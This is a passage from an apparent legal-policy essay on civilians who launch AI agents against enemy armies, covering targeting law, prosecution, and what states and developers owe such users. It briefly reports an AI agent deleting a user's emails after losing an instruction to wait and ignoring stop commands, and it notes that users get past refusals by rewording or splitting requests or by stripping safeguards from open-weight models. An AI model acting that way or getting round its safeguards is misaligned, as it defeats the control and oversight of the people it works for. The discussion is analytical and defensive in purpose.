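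The main weakness of Melzer's position is that no treaty rule expressly requires it. Melzer derives it from the principles of military necessity and humanity, and argues that a person's loss of protection from attack does not create an unrestricted right to kill them. The Israeli Supreme Court similarly held in 2006 that an army may not attack a civilian participant if it can use a less harmful means. The court accepted that arrest is sometimes impossible or too dangerous, and considered arrest most practical in occupied territory, which the army controls.

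Melzer's limit is easier to defend when the target is someone at a laptop than when the target is a gunman, because police can usually arrest an unarmed programmer safely. The limit matters most if the user is in territory that the enemy controls. State B cannot simply send police into State A, but it may be able to block or disable the agent. According to Rodenhäuser, the ICRC has urged belligerents to consider, before they use physical force against civilian hackers, whether cyber or electromagnetic means could achieve their purpose.

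### Users in countries outside the war

An agent's user can take part in a war from almost anywhere. If the programmer lived in State C, which was at peace with both sides, direct participation alone would not make it lawful for State B to attack the programmer there. The UN Charter generally forbids a state to use force on another state's territory unless that state consents, the Security Council authorises the force, or the attacking state is acting in self-defence. A late fuel delivery would be a very weak basis for claiming self-defence against State C.

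Under the law of neutrality, belligerents also may not fight on neutral territory, and neutral states should prevent others from using their territory as a base. Corn considers it unsettled how these rules apply to cyber operations. Human rights law may restrict force further, since police in a peaceful city are normally allowed to kill only to protect life. Melzer allows that all these additional limits could apply.

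A user in State C therefore has much more reason to fear arrest than a lethal attack. Corn thinks distance from the fighting may reduce the practical risk of such an attack, although surveillance and weapons reach ever further. Distance protects the servers much less, because an enemy may be able to disable them remotely.

### Known strikes on hackers

States have attacked hackers and their workplaces with bombs and drones, but the publicly known targets were not independent volunteers.

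| Date | Target | Reported result | Were they civilians? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Junaid Hussain, a British hacker in the Islamic State group | A US drone strike killed Hussain | Probably not, if Hussain had a continuous combat function |
| May 2019 | Hamas's cyber headquarters in Gaza | An Israeli air strike partly destroyed the building | Probably not, if the staff were Hamas fighters |
| Early 2026 | Officials of Iran's intelligence ministry | Israel said it had killed at least two senior officials | Unclear |
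| 4 March 2026 | The Revolutionary Guard's cyber headquarters in Tehran | Israel said it had bombed the compound; casualties unclear | No, if the staff were members of the Guard |

*In a first, Israel responds to Hamas hackers with an air strike* (Cimpanu, 2019) reports that Hussain led Islamic State's hacking groups and published personal details of US military personnel. CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity team for the EU's institutions, writes that the United States planned the strike over many months and also targeted Hussain for recruiting. *The Legal Rationale For Killing An Enemy Hacker* (Carr, 2015) argues that membership of an armed group made him a lawful target regardless of the hacking. Under Melzer's narrower test, recruiting would not be enough, so the lawfulness of targeting him would depend on whether he had a lasting role that involved direct participation.

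CERT-EU describes Israel's 2019 strike on Hamas's cyber headquarters in Gaza as probably the first true case of a physical attack in real-time response to a digital one. The two sides were already fighting, and Hamas had fired more than 430 rockets. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Israeli attack against Hamas cyber headquarters in Gaza (2019)* found no official information on casualties.

Israel said the strike of 4 March 2026 was meant to weaken Iran's ability to conduct cyber operations, according to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company. Miller noted in *Israel says it knocked out Iran’s cyber warfare headquarters* that the first reports left the damage uncertain. The Cipher Brief later reported that satellite images confirmed the compound's destruction, but it also reported that analysts were recording more reconnaissance from networks linked to Iran.

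The strikes on the intelligence ministry, which killed deputy minister Seyed Yahya Hosseini Panjaki, raise a harder question about status. Recorded Future (2026) connects Handala, the supposed activist group behind the Stryker attack, to a division under Panjaki. Israel National News announced the death of Handala's leader in *Commander of Handala hacker group eliminated* (2026), and reported that a channel affiliated with the Revolutionary Guard's intelligence organisation later confirmed that Panjaki had led the group. But hacking was not the only reason for the strike, since Israel also accused the deputy minister of directing terrorism against Jews, Western officials and opponents of the regime, according to The Jerusalem Post, which gives his name as Hamidi.

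Forbes also names Mohammad Mehdi Farhadi Ramin among those reportedly killed. The US Justice Department had charged him in 2020 with hacking American aerospace and defence companies. If officials like these belonged to an organised unit that fought for Iran, Melzer would class them as members of its armed forces. Otherwise they were civilians, and their attackers needed evidence of direct participation at the time. Public information does not show which they were.

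A Wilson Center commentary on the strikes against Islamic State hackers warned that the same standard would put "oceans of amateurs" on kill lists in later wars. Huge numbers of volunteers have since joined cyber campaigns, but there is no publicly known case of an army killing an unaffiliated civilian solely for hacking. This may be as much because such people are hard to find as because of any restraint.

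### Laptops, rented servers and data centres

An enemy may be able to attack a hacker's equipment even when it must spare the hacker. A laptop someone is using to steer an agent through an army's network could be a military objective, because it contributes to the operation and destroying it would interrupt the steering. If the user launched a hosted agent from the laptop and then went to work, destroying the laptop would achieve nothing. The rented server running the agent matters more, because disabling it may stop the operation. Once the agent has finished, the server normally becomes a civilian object again, unless someone plans to reuse it against the army.

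Data centres are a harder case because they serve many customers at once. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food delivery apps. Iranian state television said that the attacks were meant to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* argues that an attacker must establish that role before attacking, and reports finding no public evidence that any army in the war was using these centres.

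A company's data centre can be a military objective only if that particular centre is in military use or about to be. A contract with an army is not enough. Storing military intelligence or running an army's AI systems would count as military use, but having once trained a model that the army now runs elsewhere would not. Under the prevailing view, an attacker who is in doubt must treat the centre as civilian.

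If an army uses part of a data centre, the whole building normally becomes a military objective. States disagree about whether an attacker must count damage to the civilian servers inside. The United States and Israel hold that it need not if it cannot strike one part of the building without the rest. The ICRC holds that the attacker must count that damage when judging proportionality. Under both views, the attacker must consider harm to people inside and to nearby civilian objects.

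Suppose one of 10,000 servers in a building runs a hostile agent and the others serve shops, schools and clinics. Bombing the building to stop that agent would almost certainly be excessive on the ICRC's view. If State B can disable the server remotely, it would also struggle to justify the bombing as necessary. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) stresses that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians.

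### Arrest and prosecution

A captured civilian has no combatant immunity, so State B can prosecute a user for damaging even a military computer. It can do so whether or not the operation met the test for direct participation, since breaking into a network is usually a crime in peacetime too.

State B may also intern a user without a criminal trial. Corn explains that a state may intern an enemy civilian on its own territory only if its security makes this "absolutely necessary", and in occupied territory only for "imperative reasons of security". The state must review the internment periodically. The United States would detain members of organised armed groups until the conflict ends, but a lone user belongs to no such group.

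States outside a war can prosecute hackers too. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced two indictments against Victoria Dubranova, a 33-year-old Ukrainian national who had been extradited to the United States earlier that year. Prosecutors accuse her of supporting attacks by two pro-Russian groups, CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn and NoName057(16). Prosecutors say the Russian government backed both groups. Dubranova pleaded not guilty in both cases, and the court set trials for February and April 2026. The maximum sentence is 27 years in one case and five in the other, SecurityWeek reports.

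Even volunteers who think they are serving a state may stand trial as ordinary criminals. Kyiv Post's *US Charges Ukrainian National Over Cyberattacks Backed by Russian State Hackers* links the NoName057(16) indictment to an international operation that the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust coordinated in summer 2025. It also reports that the United States offers up to $10 million for information about people tied to NoName057(16), and up to $2 million for the other group.

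Prosecutors face the same problem of linking a person to an operation, and courts demand more proof than commanders do. But prosecutors can wait for a suspect to travel, a witness to come forward or a company to release its records.

### The ICRC's eight rules

The ICRC's 2023 *Eight rules for "civilian hackers" during war* restates existing law in plain language and adds no new duties. Rodenhäuser explains which rules apply only to attacks in the IHL sense and which breaches may be war crimes.

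| Rule | Operations covered | Can a breach be a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do not direct cyber attacks at civilian objects | Attacks | Yes |
| 2. Do not use tools that spread automatically and cause indiscriminate damage | Attacks | Yes |
| 3. When attacking a military objective, do everything feasible to avoid or minimise harm to civilians | Attacks | In certain circumstances |
| 4. Do not conduct any operation against medical or humanitarian facilities | All | Yes |
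| 5. Do not attack objects that people need to survive or that can release dangerous forces | Partly limited to attacks | Yes |
| 6. Do not threaten violence to spread terror among civilians | All | Not on Rodenhäuser's list |
| 7. Do not incite violations of IHL | All | Not on Rodenhäuser's list |
| 8. Follow these rules even if the enemy does not | All | Yes |

Hackers often ignore the first rule. ICRC (2025) writes that analysts have counted dozens of civilian hacker groups in recent conflicts, and that these groups often choose civilian targets.

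Most IHL treaties address states and parties to a conflict, so a volunteer might argue that the rules do not apply to private individuals. Rodenhäuser answers by citing a long line of trials. After the Second World War, a US military tribunal convicted German industrialists and held that the laws of war bound private individuals as well as officials. The Rwanda tribunal later rejected a requirement that a war criminal have a special relationship with one side. If these rules had not bound individuals, the courts would have punished people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them. This argument is very strong for rules whose breach is a war crime. For other rules, Rodenhäuser relies more on the purpose of IHL, which would offer civilians little protection if private hackers could ignore it.

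The International Criminal Court (ICC) may also try people for war crimes they commit online. In December 2025 its prosecutor published a policy confirming that the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, applies fully to conduct in cyberspace, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Corn had written that August that this idea was uncontroversial but untested. The policy sets out how the prosecutor intends to proceed, but judges must still decide disputed points, such as whether disabling a computer is an attack.

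### Precautions when an agent chooses the target

In explaining the third rule, the ICRC tells hackers to research and understand an operation's effects before conducting it. If they have entered a system but do not understand the possible consequences, they must stop. A user who gives an agent only an objective cannot research the target beforehand, because the agent has not yet chosen one.

The user can still research the possible targets. When several military objectives offer a similar advantage, Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. Suppose State B has ten fuel depots, two of which supply hospitals, and the agent has a 1 in 20 chance of disrupting each one. Excluding those two removes the obvious danger to hospitals but lowers the overall chance of success from 50% to 40%.

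Telling the agent to avoid hospitals is not enough, because it can lose the instruction. In February 2026, an agent deleted a user's emails after losing an express instruction to wait. The user can take better precautions that don't rely on the agent's memory, such as restricting which systems it can reach, requiring approval before it disrupts anything, setting an automatic time limit and keeping a reliable way to stop it. Someone who must approve the final step has a chance to notice that the chosen depot serves a hospital.

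A civilian has less information than an army and may be unable to find out whom each depot supplies. The duty covers only feasible precautions, but it is always feasible to refrain from launching the agent. If the operation amounts to an attack, an instruction that lets the agent choose any target without limits or supervision is therefore very hard to reconcile with the third rule.

### Whether the user intended to harm the hospital

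Carelessness alone is usually not enough for a war crime. Corn notes that many Rome Statute crimes require the accused to have "intentionally" directed an attack at a protected target. For disproportionate attacks, the accused must also have known the attack would cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. Under the Statute's general rule, people intend a result if they mean to cause it or know it will follow in the ordinary course of events.

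A user who tells an agent to cut off a hospital's fuel intends that result. So does a user who wants only to delay a brigade but knows that the hospital will inevitably lose its fuel too. A user who suspects that hospitals may suffer and decides not to check is reckless, and the ICC's general rule probably does not cover recklessness. The Yugoslavia tribunal, however, held in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A reckless user might therefore escape conviction at the ICC but not in a national court that follows the tribunal.

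Giving an agent more freedom makes the user's intent harder to prove, because a user who didn't choose which depot to attack can credibly deny knowing whom it supplied. Prosecutors cannot easily avoid this problem by treating the user as a commander who failed to control a subordinate, because the subordinate must have committed a crime, and software cannot commit one. But the agent's records may be unusually good evidence. If they show that the agent reported that the depot supplied a hospital, and that the user read the message and told it to continue, the user can no longer claim ignorance.

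An attack on a supplier could realistically harm the hospitals it serves. The Soufan Center (2026) reports that some hospitals temporarily stopped transmitting patients' vital signs after the attack on Stryker in March 2026. Stryker makes medical equipment, so anyone who disabled its systems could expect harm to hospitals. The risk to hospitals is less obvious when the target is a fuel depot, but a user who looked into the depot's customers might discover it.

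### What the programmer faces

State B would probably break the law if it killed the programmer after Thursday's failure, because the programmer's participation most likely ended on Monday morning. Even if State B held that participation lasted until the agent stopped, it would have to identify the programmer reliably and avoid excessive harm to people nearby. State B could lawfully disable the server running the agent, but bombing the whole data centre would be very hard to justify.

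A criminal trial is the more realistic risk. If the programmer enters State B, or a country willing to extradite, State B could prosecute the damage to the dispatch system as an ordinary crime. The programmer's good intentions towards State A would be no defence, and disrupting the hospital could lengthen the sentence.

A war-crimes conviction is unlikely on these facts. A depot that supplies a brigade is a military objective, the programmer did not aim at the hospital, and nothing suggests that the programmer knew about the hospital's fuel deliveries or that any patient was hurt. But the programmer probably broke IHL by not trying to find out what else the army's fuel depots supplied and by leaving nobody to stop the agent when the hospital's deliveries failed.

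## What states and developers owe civilian users in wartime

Nothing in the fuel-depot case suggests that anyone warned the programmer that launching the agent could get them attacked or imprisoned. State A has duties under IHL to protect its civilians and to keep them within the law. The company that rented out the agent has almost none, though other laws may apply to it.

### When a state answers for a volunteer hacker

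A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues point out that it remains responsible if its agents pose as independent hacktivists.

Lawyers disagree about how much control is enough. Greipl and colleagues explain that the International Court of Justice asks whether the state had effective control over the wrongful act itself. For organised armed groups, the ICRC requires only overall control, meaning the state helps plan and supervise the group's military operations as well as financing or equipping it. Money and equipment alone are not enough on either view. If State A had only paid for 1,000 volunteers to subscribe to an AI agent, it would not be responsible for everything they did with it.

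A state can also become responsible for an act by instructing someone to commit it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, looks for instructions specific to that act. That test is harder to apply when an agent chooses the target. Suppose a State A ministry asks a volunteer to launch an agent against State B's military fuel supply, and the agent picks a depot that also serves a hospital. Even if State A never mentioned that depot, it should answer for failing to take precautions, because it asked for the launch without finding out which depots serve hospitals. It would have a better excuse if the agent had strayed from its task and wiped a bank's records.

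The programmer acted alone and on nobody's instructions, so State A is not responsible for the launch.

### What a state owes when it controls nobody

States must also try to prevent civilians under their authority from violating IHL. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state must take all feasible measures but does not breach the duty just because one hacker violates IHL anyway. Greipl and colleagues suggest explaining the rules through social media, apps and radio, and asking hacker groups to adopt codes of conduct. States must also have and enforce laws against cyber operations that violate IHL. According to Rodenhäuser and colleagues, some governments have asked their citizens not to conduct cyber operations connected with armed conflicts.

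What a state can feasibly do depends partly on what it knows. State A could hardly have stopped a programmer who told nobody, but it could do a lot about a public channel that lists hospitals as targets for 100,000 subscribers. However, the government best placed to restrain volunteers often benefits from their work, and it may not want to prosecute people the public admires. Greipl and colleagues want a set of good practices to clarify the duty, which would at least make it easier to tell when a government has ignored it.

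IHL does not forbid governments to encourage adults to take part in hostilities, but it does forbid encouraging them to violate IHL. A minister can probably ask volunteers to flood an enemy army's supply system, but probably cannot lawfully give them a list of civilian banks to target, because IHL prohibits directing cyber operations against civilian objects. The lawful request is more dangerous for the volunteers, because those who disrupt the army may lose their protection from attack, while those who flood a bank's website will usually keep it.

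Additional Protocol I requires each party to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations, to the maximum extent feasible. Greipl and colleagues think governments should consider this rule carefully before promoting tools that could draw much of the population into the conflict. They say a state that intends to use civilians in activities close to the fighting should bring them into its armed forces or at least inform them of the risks and their obligations.

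The ICRC's 2023 report *Protecting Civilians Against Digital Threats During Armed Conflict* went further and recommended that warring parties not encourage civilians to take a direct part in hostilities through digital operations. The report came from an advisory board of 18 leaders and experts, chaired by the ICRC's president. Its recommendation would be the safest policy for civilians, but a government facing invasion is unlikely to follow it.

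### Whether a state must warn the users of its app

Greipl and colleagues argue that a state should warn civilians whom it prompts to take part. They rely on the duty to take constant care to spare civilians in military operations, which they say "suggests an obligation to at least inform and warn". An app for reporting enemy movements should explain the risks and legal consequences when people download, install and use it. It should also tell them how to reduce the danger.

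No treaty mentions warnings in apps, so it is an interpretation to say that the duty of constant care requires them. A government could object that the duty does not apply because publishing an app is not a military operation. That objection is stronger if a minister merely praises volunteers on social media than if an app sends sightings straight to air-defence crews, where it is weak because the app is part of how the army fights.

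A state that offers its citizens an AI agent has at least as much reason to warn them as one that offers an app. A person who photographs a drone knows roughly when they are helping the army, but an agent can continue an operation while its user is asleep. State A offered the programmer neither an app nor an agent, so on these facts it owed only the more general effort to make IHL known.

Children need more than a warning, since they too can lose protection from attack by taking part in hostilities. IHL and human rights law forbid their direct participation and sometimes their indirect participation. Parties must take all feasible measures to prevent it, which Greipl and colleagues think could include restricting children's access to digital tools they could use to take part. If a government adds a reporting function to an app that already holds each user's date of birth, it can easily withhold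 that function from children. Asking users to tick a box to confirm they are adults would be a poor substitute.

### Law that binds developers

In principle, IHL places no obligations directly on private technology companies. It binds staff whose acts are connected with an armed conflict, and states can impose further duties through national law. No rule of IHL requires a developer to warn users that they may lose protection from attack. No other law seems to require this warning specifically, but several kinds of law can make a developer liable for what it sells or fails to say.

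The most serious legal risk for developers is criminal liability for complicity in war crimes. The International Criminal Court can try executives but not companies, because states rejected a proposal to include companies when they drafted the Rome Statute. *Of Code and Consequence* cites the Zyklon B case, in which a British military court convicted two businessmen after the Second World War for supplying poison gas that they knew the SS was using to kill prisoners.

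The ICC prosecutor promised in a December 2025 policy to pursue "both the perpetrators and the facilitators" of cyber-enabled crimes, GMA Network reports. ASIL describes the policy as the first major policy response by an international prosecuting authority to new technologies. Wilmshurst (2026), in *Securing justice cyber-enabled international crimes*, expects prosecutions of these crimes to use some of the same methods and institutions as ordinary cybercrime cases. A developer's account records could therefore become evidence against its executives as well as its users.

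Supplying an agent that somebody later misuses is still far from complicity. Under the Rome Statute, people who aid a crime must act for the purpose of facilitating it, although other international tribunals have accepted knowledge as enough. An executive who knows only that some customers probably misuse the agent meets neither standard, but one who learns that a particular user is cutting off power to hospitals, and keeps the account open to help that user continue, could meet both. In the programmer's case, there was probably no war crime to assist.

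Suppliers of military AI are more exposed to liability than companies that rent out general-purpose agents. ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026) considers whether companies that provide AI targeting systems could be liable under the Rome Statute. Many of these products will need constant monitoring and updates from the supplier while an army uses them, according to SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026). A supplier that keeps adjusting a targeting system is likely to learn much more about its use than a company that rents out an agent.

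Sanctions and export rules can also bind developers. Sanctions typically forbid companies from dealing with listed people, organisations or territories, and export rules can restrict who may receive certain technology. If the programmer had been on a sanctions list binding on the company, it might have had to refuse the subscription. Governments make these rules to serve their foreign policy. The rules may prevent some people from using an agent, but they do not require anyone to explain the dangers to those who do use it.

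### What EU product law adds from 9 December 2026

EU rules that take effect on 9 December 2026 treat software, including AI systems, as a product. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that anyone who offers an app or AI tool commercially will be liable for damage it causes, even if they are not at fault. Manufacturers can be liable for faulty updates and for failing to provide security updates while they still control the software. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) adds that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

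The rules come from a directive, which each member state must write into its own law. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

Product liability depends on a defect. If the programmer's agent had been an EU product, and a patient had died because the generators ran out of fuel, the family would have had to argue that the agent was defective. That would be hard if the agent had done what its user asked, but easier if it had kept going after the user ordered it to stop.

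Missing safety information can also make a product defective, so these rules might indirectly give developers a reason to warn users. A user who launched an agent against an army and was then injured by a missile could argue that the company should have explained this danger. The company would reply that the user deliberately hacked an army, probably in breach of its terms, and that the army decided to fire. The company would probably win, though courts have yet to test such a claim under the new rules.

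The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies involved in one AI system. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are split over whether to bring liability rules back.

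The EU's AI Act does not fill the gap for wartime users. Authorities began enforcing the Act and its new transparency rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Those rules cover matters such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, which does not warn them that using it may make them a target.

### Voluntary standards for developers

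The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, call on companies to identify, prevent and reduce the harm they cause or contribute to. A UN working group asks for greater care in areas affected by armed conflict. A developer following this guidance would ask whether customers in a warring state were using its agent against armies, and what might happen to those customers as a result. Warning them would be a natural response, but the Principles are not binding.

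The ICRC asks technology companies to assess how armed forces and others might use their products in a conflict, avoid contributing to violations of IHL, and reduce the risks to civilians. In 2023 it also advised them to monitor wartime use, according to The Record's *Red Cross says tech companies should protect civilians during conflicts*. Greipl and colleagues recommend IHL training for employees whose work relates to a conflict, and want companies to assess the risks to customers and staff.

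States and the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement adopted a resolution on digital threats by consensus in October 2024. De Kerviler's *Protection of civilians against digital threats* quotes the resolution's concern that civilians who join digital operations "may not be aware of the risks involved" or the legal limits. A warning would address this problem. The resolution gives political support for acting on it but does not create a legal duty for developers.

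Khotcholava (2026), in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, argues that states need a shared framework for responsible industry behaviour because companies make important design choices long before any army uses a system. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, agree that designers should think about IHL early, but warn that states may rely too much on industry to make military AI lawful. The same danger exists with civilian users, because State A cannot fulfil its own duty to make IHL known by relying on a software company to show them a message.

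### Warnings that appear when they matter

A warning about armed conflict is more useful if it appears when someone asks an AI agent to act against an army. A general sentence in a company's terms of service would protect almost nobody, because few people would read it. The warning could appear for requests against any army, so the company would not have to decide whether a particular conflict legally counts as a war.

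The software would make mistakes. Suppose 100,000 people use an agent and 100 of them ask it to disrupt an army. The software correctly flags 90 of those requests and wrongly flags 1% of the other users. It would show the warning to 90 people who need it and 999 who don't, so about 11 of every 12 warnings would go to the wrong person. This is tolerable for a message that takes a minute to read. The same error rate would be a much bigger problem if the company blocked those users' accounts, and could endanger innocent people if the company reported them to a government.

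Some people will read the warning and go ahead anyway, and a few may find the danger attractive. A badly written warning could also teach users to exploit legal uncertainty, for instance by giving the AI tool vaguer instructions.

A person who ignores a warning can also no longer plausibly claim to be unaware of taking part in hostilities, and a prosecutor could use the warning as evidence of what they knew. Anyone who learns of the danger can avoid it by not launching the agent, so this added legal risk is less unfair than it may seem.

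### Refusals and developers' policies

Refusing to carry out the operation protects both the user and the people the agent might harm. Companies already set such limits. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revised policy permits some defence work, including cybersecurity and logistics, but requires meaningful human oversight and prohibits developing or using weapons and building systems intended to injure or kill. After a public backlash, OpenAI explained that this rules out using its systems in autonomous weapons or as a direct aid to lethal targeting.

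These limits mainly protect the targets of an attack, and do not address what an enemy might do to the user. It is also arguable whether they cover the programmer's request. Software that stops fuel deliveries might count as a weapon, but its user could call it a logistics tool. A clear ban on disrupting other people's systems without permission would avoid that argument. A Contrario ICL points out that companies can revise such limits, so they are less stable than law.

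Developers enforce their policies by closing accounts and publishing reports of misuse, such as OpenAI's on the Iranian group CyberAv3ngers and Anthropic's on the Russian group Midnight Blizzard. These reports help potential victims defend themselves, but a volunteer who reads about a foreign intelligence service learns little about their own legal risks. Midnight Blizzard also used Claude for many months, which suggests that a determined group can keep finding ways to use a commercial model.

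Users can get around a refusal by rewording the request or dividing it into harmless-looking parts. Refusals can also stop legitimate work, because a hospital employee who asks an agent to find weaknesses in the hospital's network may use almost the same words as an attacker.

Refusals may also favour one side in a war. A company in State A that blocks operations against State A's army but allows them against State B's has taken sides. Applying one rule to everyone is fairer, but it may still affect the two sides unequally. If State A's volunteers depend on commercial agents while State B has built its own, the rule will restrain State A's side more. That is a real disadvantage for State A, but it is a weak argument for helping civilians join the fighting, because State A can still recruit people with the right skills into its armed forces.

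### Verified access and regional limits

A developer can give its most capable models only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked, instead of refusing everyone. Saito and colleagues note that Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Defenders can then fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally capable tool.

It can be hard to decide who counts as a defender. A large software company can prove what it does, but a clinic with one technician in a besieged city may not have the time or documents to do so. Attackers can also gain access meant for defenders, and British officials have already found some using illegally resold accounts. Even defensive work may count as direct participation in hostilities. Greipl and colleagues say that sharing information about threats to protect civilian systems is not direct participation, but sharing it to protect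 a military objective might be. A company that gives wartime defenders special access should tell them about this difference.

Limits by region are cruder. A developer could block its agent throughout two warring states, but this would also cut off people who use it to translate medical instructions or find a safe route. The 2024 resolution stresses that civilians need digital technology to learn where they can find safety. The block would miss volunteers outside the region, and people inside it could get around the block by hiding their location.

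A narrower limit would cause less harm. The company could keep the agent available for ordinary tasks in State A and State B, but block it from acting on computer systems unless the user has shown that they control them. The company would have little reason to confine this restriction to a war zone, since a volunteer in State C can do the same damage.

### Stop controls and separate servers

An agent needs a stop control that works even if the agent ignores commands to stop, as the email-deleting agent did. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers can end the program from outside and cut its network connection. The developer can also set a time limit so that a forgotten agent doesn't keep running for days.

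Stopping an agent does not necessarily undo what it has done. It may have left another program running on the target's network, or changed a system in a way that someone must repair. If it was about to restore a hospital's fuel deliveries, an abrupt stop could leave them cut off. Developers could reduce this problem by having agents record each change and how to reverse it, but a user attacking an enemy army is unlikely to care about reversing the changes.

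If the law is read to mean that civilians directly participate in hostilities for as long as they control an AI agent, a working stop button extends the time during which they can lawfully be attacked, because it keeps them in control. It would be better to reject that reading than to sell agents that nobody can stop.

Greipl and colleagues recommend that companies keep systems used by armed forces separate from those used by civilian customers, where feasible. An attack on a military server is then less likely to interrupt a school or clinic. Separation can be expensive or technically impossible, and companies may need to arrange it before a war starts. It also does little about civilian hackers. The programmer is an ordinary customer, so the hostile agent would run on the civilian side, alongside the schools and clinics.

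### Logging what the user asked for

Saito and colleagues propose that companies record how much of an operation the user specified at launch. They argue that existing tools for overseeing AI do not record which decisions the user made and which the agent made later. Capability tests measure what a model can do, watermarks help to show which model produced a text, and access controls limit who may use a system.

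Saito and colleagues propose that a company hosting agents examine the user's instruction and settings when an agent starts, and assign the launch a level from 1 to 5. The company would store the level in its audit log with the identities of the customer and the model. Saito and colleagues expect the proposal to become more useful as people move from running agents themselves to renting them.

They also identify several serious weaknesses:

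- People who run agents on their own computers need no hosting company, so nobody creates a log.
- Recording a hostile operation could expose the company to legal liability, and no existing regulatory framework requires the record.
- The log would cost money without attracting customers, and might draw the attention of regulators.
- Current systems cannot guarantee that nobody has altered a log.
- Users could spread a Level 5 instruction over several linked requests so that it looks more detailed, which means the company would have to examine the whole series.
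- Some instructions fall between two levels, so the company would need rules for borderline cases.

The level alone would also be weak evidence, because it doesn't show what harm the user asked for or what they forbade. The full instruction would be much more useful, along with the times when the user launched the agent, changed its task or tried to stop it.

Such a log could help an innocent user prove that somebody had hijacked the agent. In the programmer's case, it could show that nobody gave the agent new instructions after 09:00 on Monday, which would support the view that participation ended then. But if State B got the log by hacking the company, bribing an employee or capturing a server, it would learn who launched the agent and why. State B could then use a record that Saito and colleagues want for legal classification to choose people to kill or arrest.

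A company could reduce this danger by deleting logs early, but investigators may need them long after the operation. Alternatively, the user could keep the instruction while the company keeps only its hash, a short code calculated from the text. Changing even one word gives a different hash, so if the user later shows the instruction to a court, the court can recalculate the hash and compare it with the company's record. The program should add a long random string to the text before calculating the hash. Otherwise, an enemy who stole the hashes could calculate the hash of a likely instruction, such as "disrupt State B's fuel", and look for a match.

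This method lets users prove their innocence without giving the company a readable record of what they asked. But a guilty user can delete the instruction, and prosecutors cannot work out what it said from the hash alone. The method also works only if the company does not keep the instruction elsewhere, for instance to detect misuse. Developers therefore have to choose between protecting users from an enemy and preserving evidence against those users.

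The best compromise may be to keep full logs for a short, fixed period, store them outside the warring states, and release them only under a court order. Companies should also tell users that the logs exist, so that users can decide not to launch the agent rather than learn about the logs after an enemy has stolen them.

### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run the model on their own computer. The developer then cannot close their account, see their instructions or stop the agent. A developer can train the model to refuse hostile requests, but users can often remove that training. Open-source agent software is just as easy to obtain.

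The table applies each measure to the fuel-depot case, and then to a version in which the programmer runs an open-weight model at home.

| Measure | Rented agent | Open-weight model at home |
|---|---|---|
| Warning at launch | The programmer learns of the risks, but may continue | Appears only if the software includes it and nobody has removed it |
| Refusal | The launch fails, unless the programmer disguises the request | The programmer can remove the refusal or choose another model |
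| Verified access | The programmer gets no access to the strongest hacking abilities | No effect |
| Regional limit | The programmer must hide that they are in State A | No effect |
| Automatic stop after 24 hours | The run ends on Tuesday at 09:00, 46 hours before the depot fails | The programmer can switch the limit off |
| Separate military servers | No effect, since the programmer is a civilian customer | No effect |
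| Log of the instruction | Preserves evidence, but does not prevent the failure | Exists only if the programmer keeps one |

Users can remove safeguards from open-weight models, which is a strong reason not to rely on developers alone. Safeguards can still help, because many volunteers use whatever is easiest. Most of the IT Army's volunteers used ready-made tools, and someone who joins a campaign on impulse may keep the default settings. That person is also less likely to know the legal risks than an experienced hacker who removes a safeguard. People who publish agent software could therefore include a warning and a time limit by default, even though skilled users can delete both.

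State duties matter more where developers' controls are weak. A government can explain the law to everyone on its territory, whichever model they use, and can prosecute people for how they use it. It can also stop praising operations that it would never allow its own army to conduct.

### A warning for the programmer

A company that showed the programmer a warning and then carried out the operation would be in an awkward position, since it would have recognised the hostile purpose and helped anyway. A company that hosts an agent should therefore refuse the request and explain the risks, so that the user does not simply try another tool without knowing them. The message might read:

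> You have asked this agent to disrupt fuel supplies to State B's army. This service does not carry out such operations. Before you try to do it another way, you should know the risks. State B's forces may have a legal right to attack you while you take part, even if you are a civilian at home. Lawyers disagree about how long this lasts when an AI agent does the work. Letting the agent choose the target may not protect you. An attack on you could also kill people nearby. You do not have a soldier's immunity from prosecution. State B could put you on trial years from now, and other countries might arrest you. The law of war applies to you. A depot that supplies an army may also supply a hospital. If you cannot find out who else would lose fuel, do not go ahead. If you have already started an operation, stop it now.

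The wording uses "may" for State B's right to attack because that right depends on the likely harm and on a disputed reading of direct causation. It leaves out the five specification levels because they could help a user write an instruction that looks less hostile. If State A itself offered the agent, it would have to replace the sentence about refusing, and it should keep children from using the agent.

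The advice about hospitals could make the most practical difference. A programmer determined to help State A may accept the danger to themselves but may never have thought about the generators. If they went ahead without checking after reading this message, they could no longer say that the risk to a hospital had never occurred to them.
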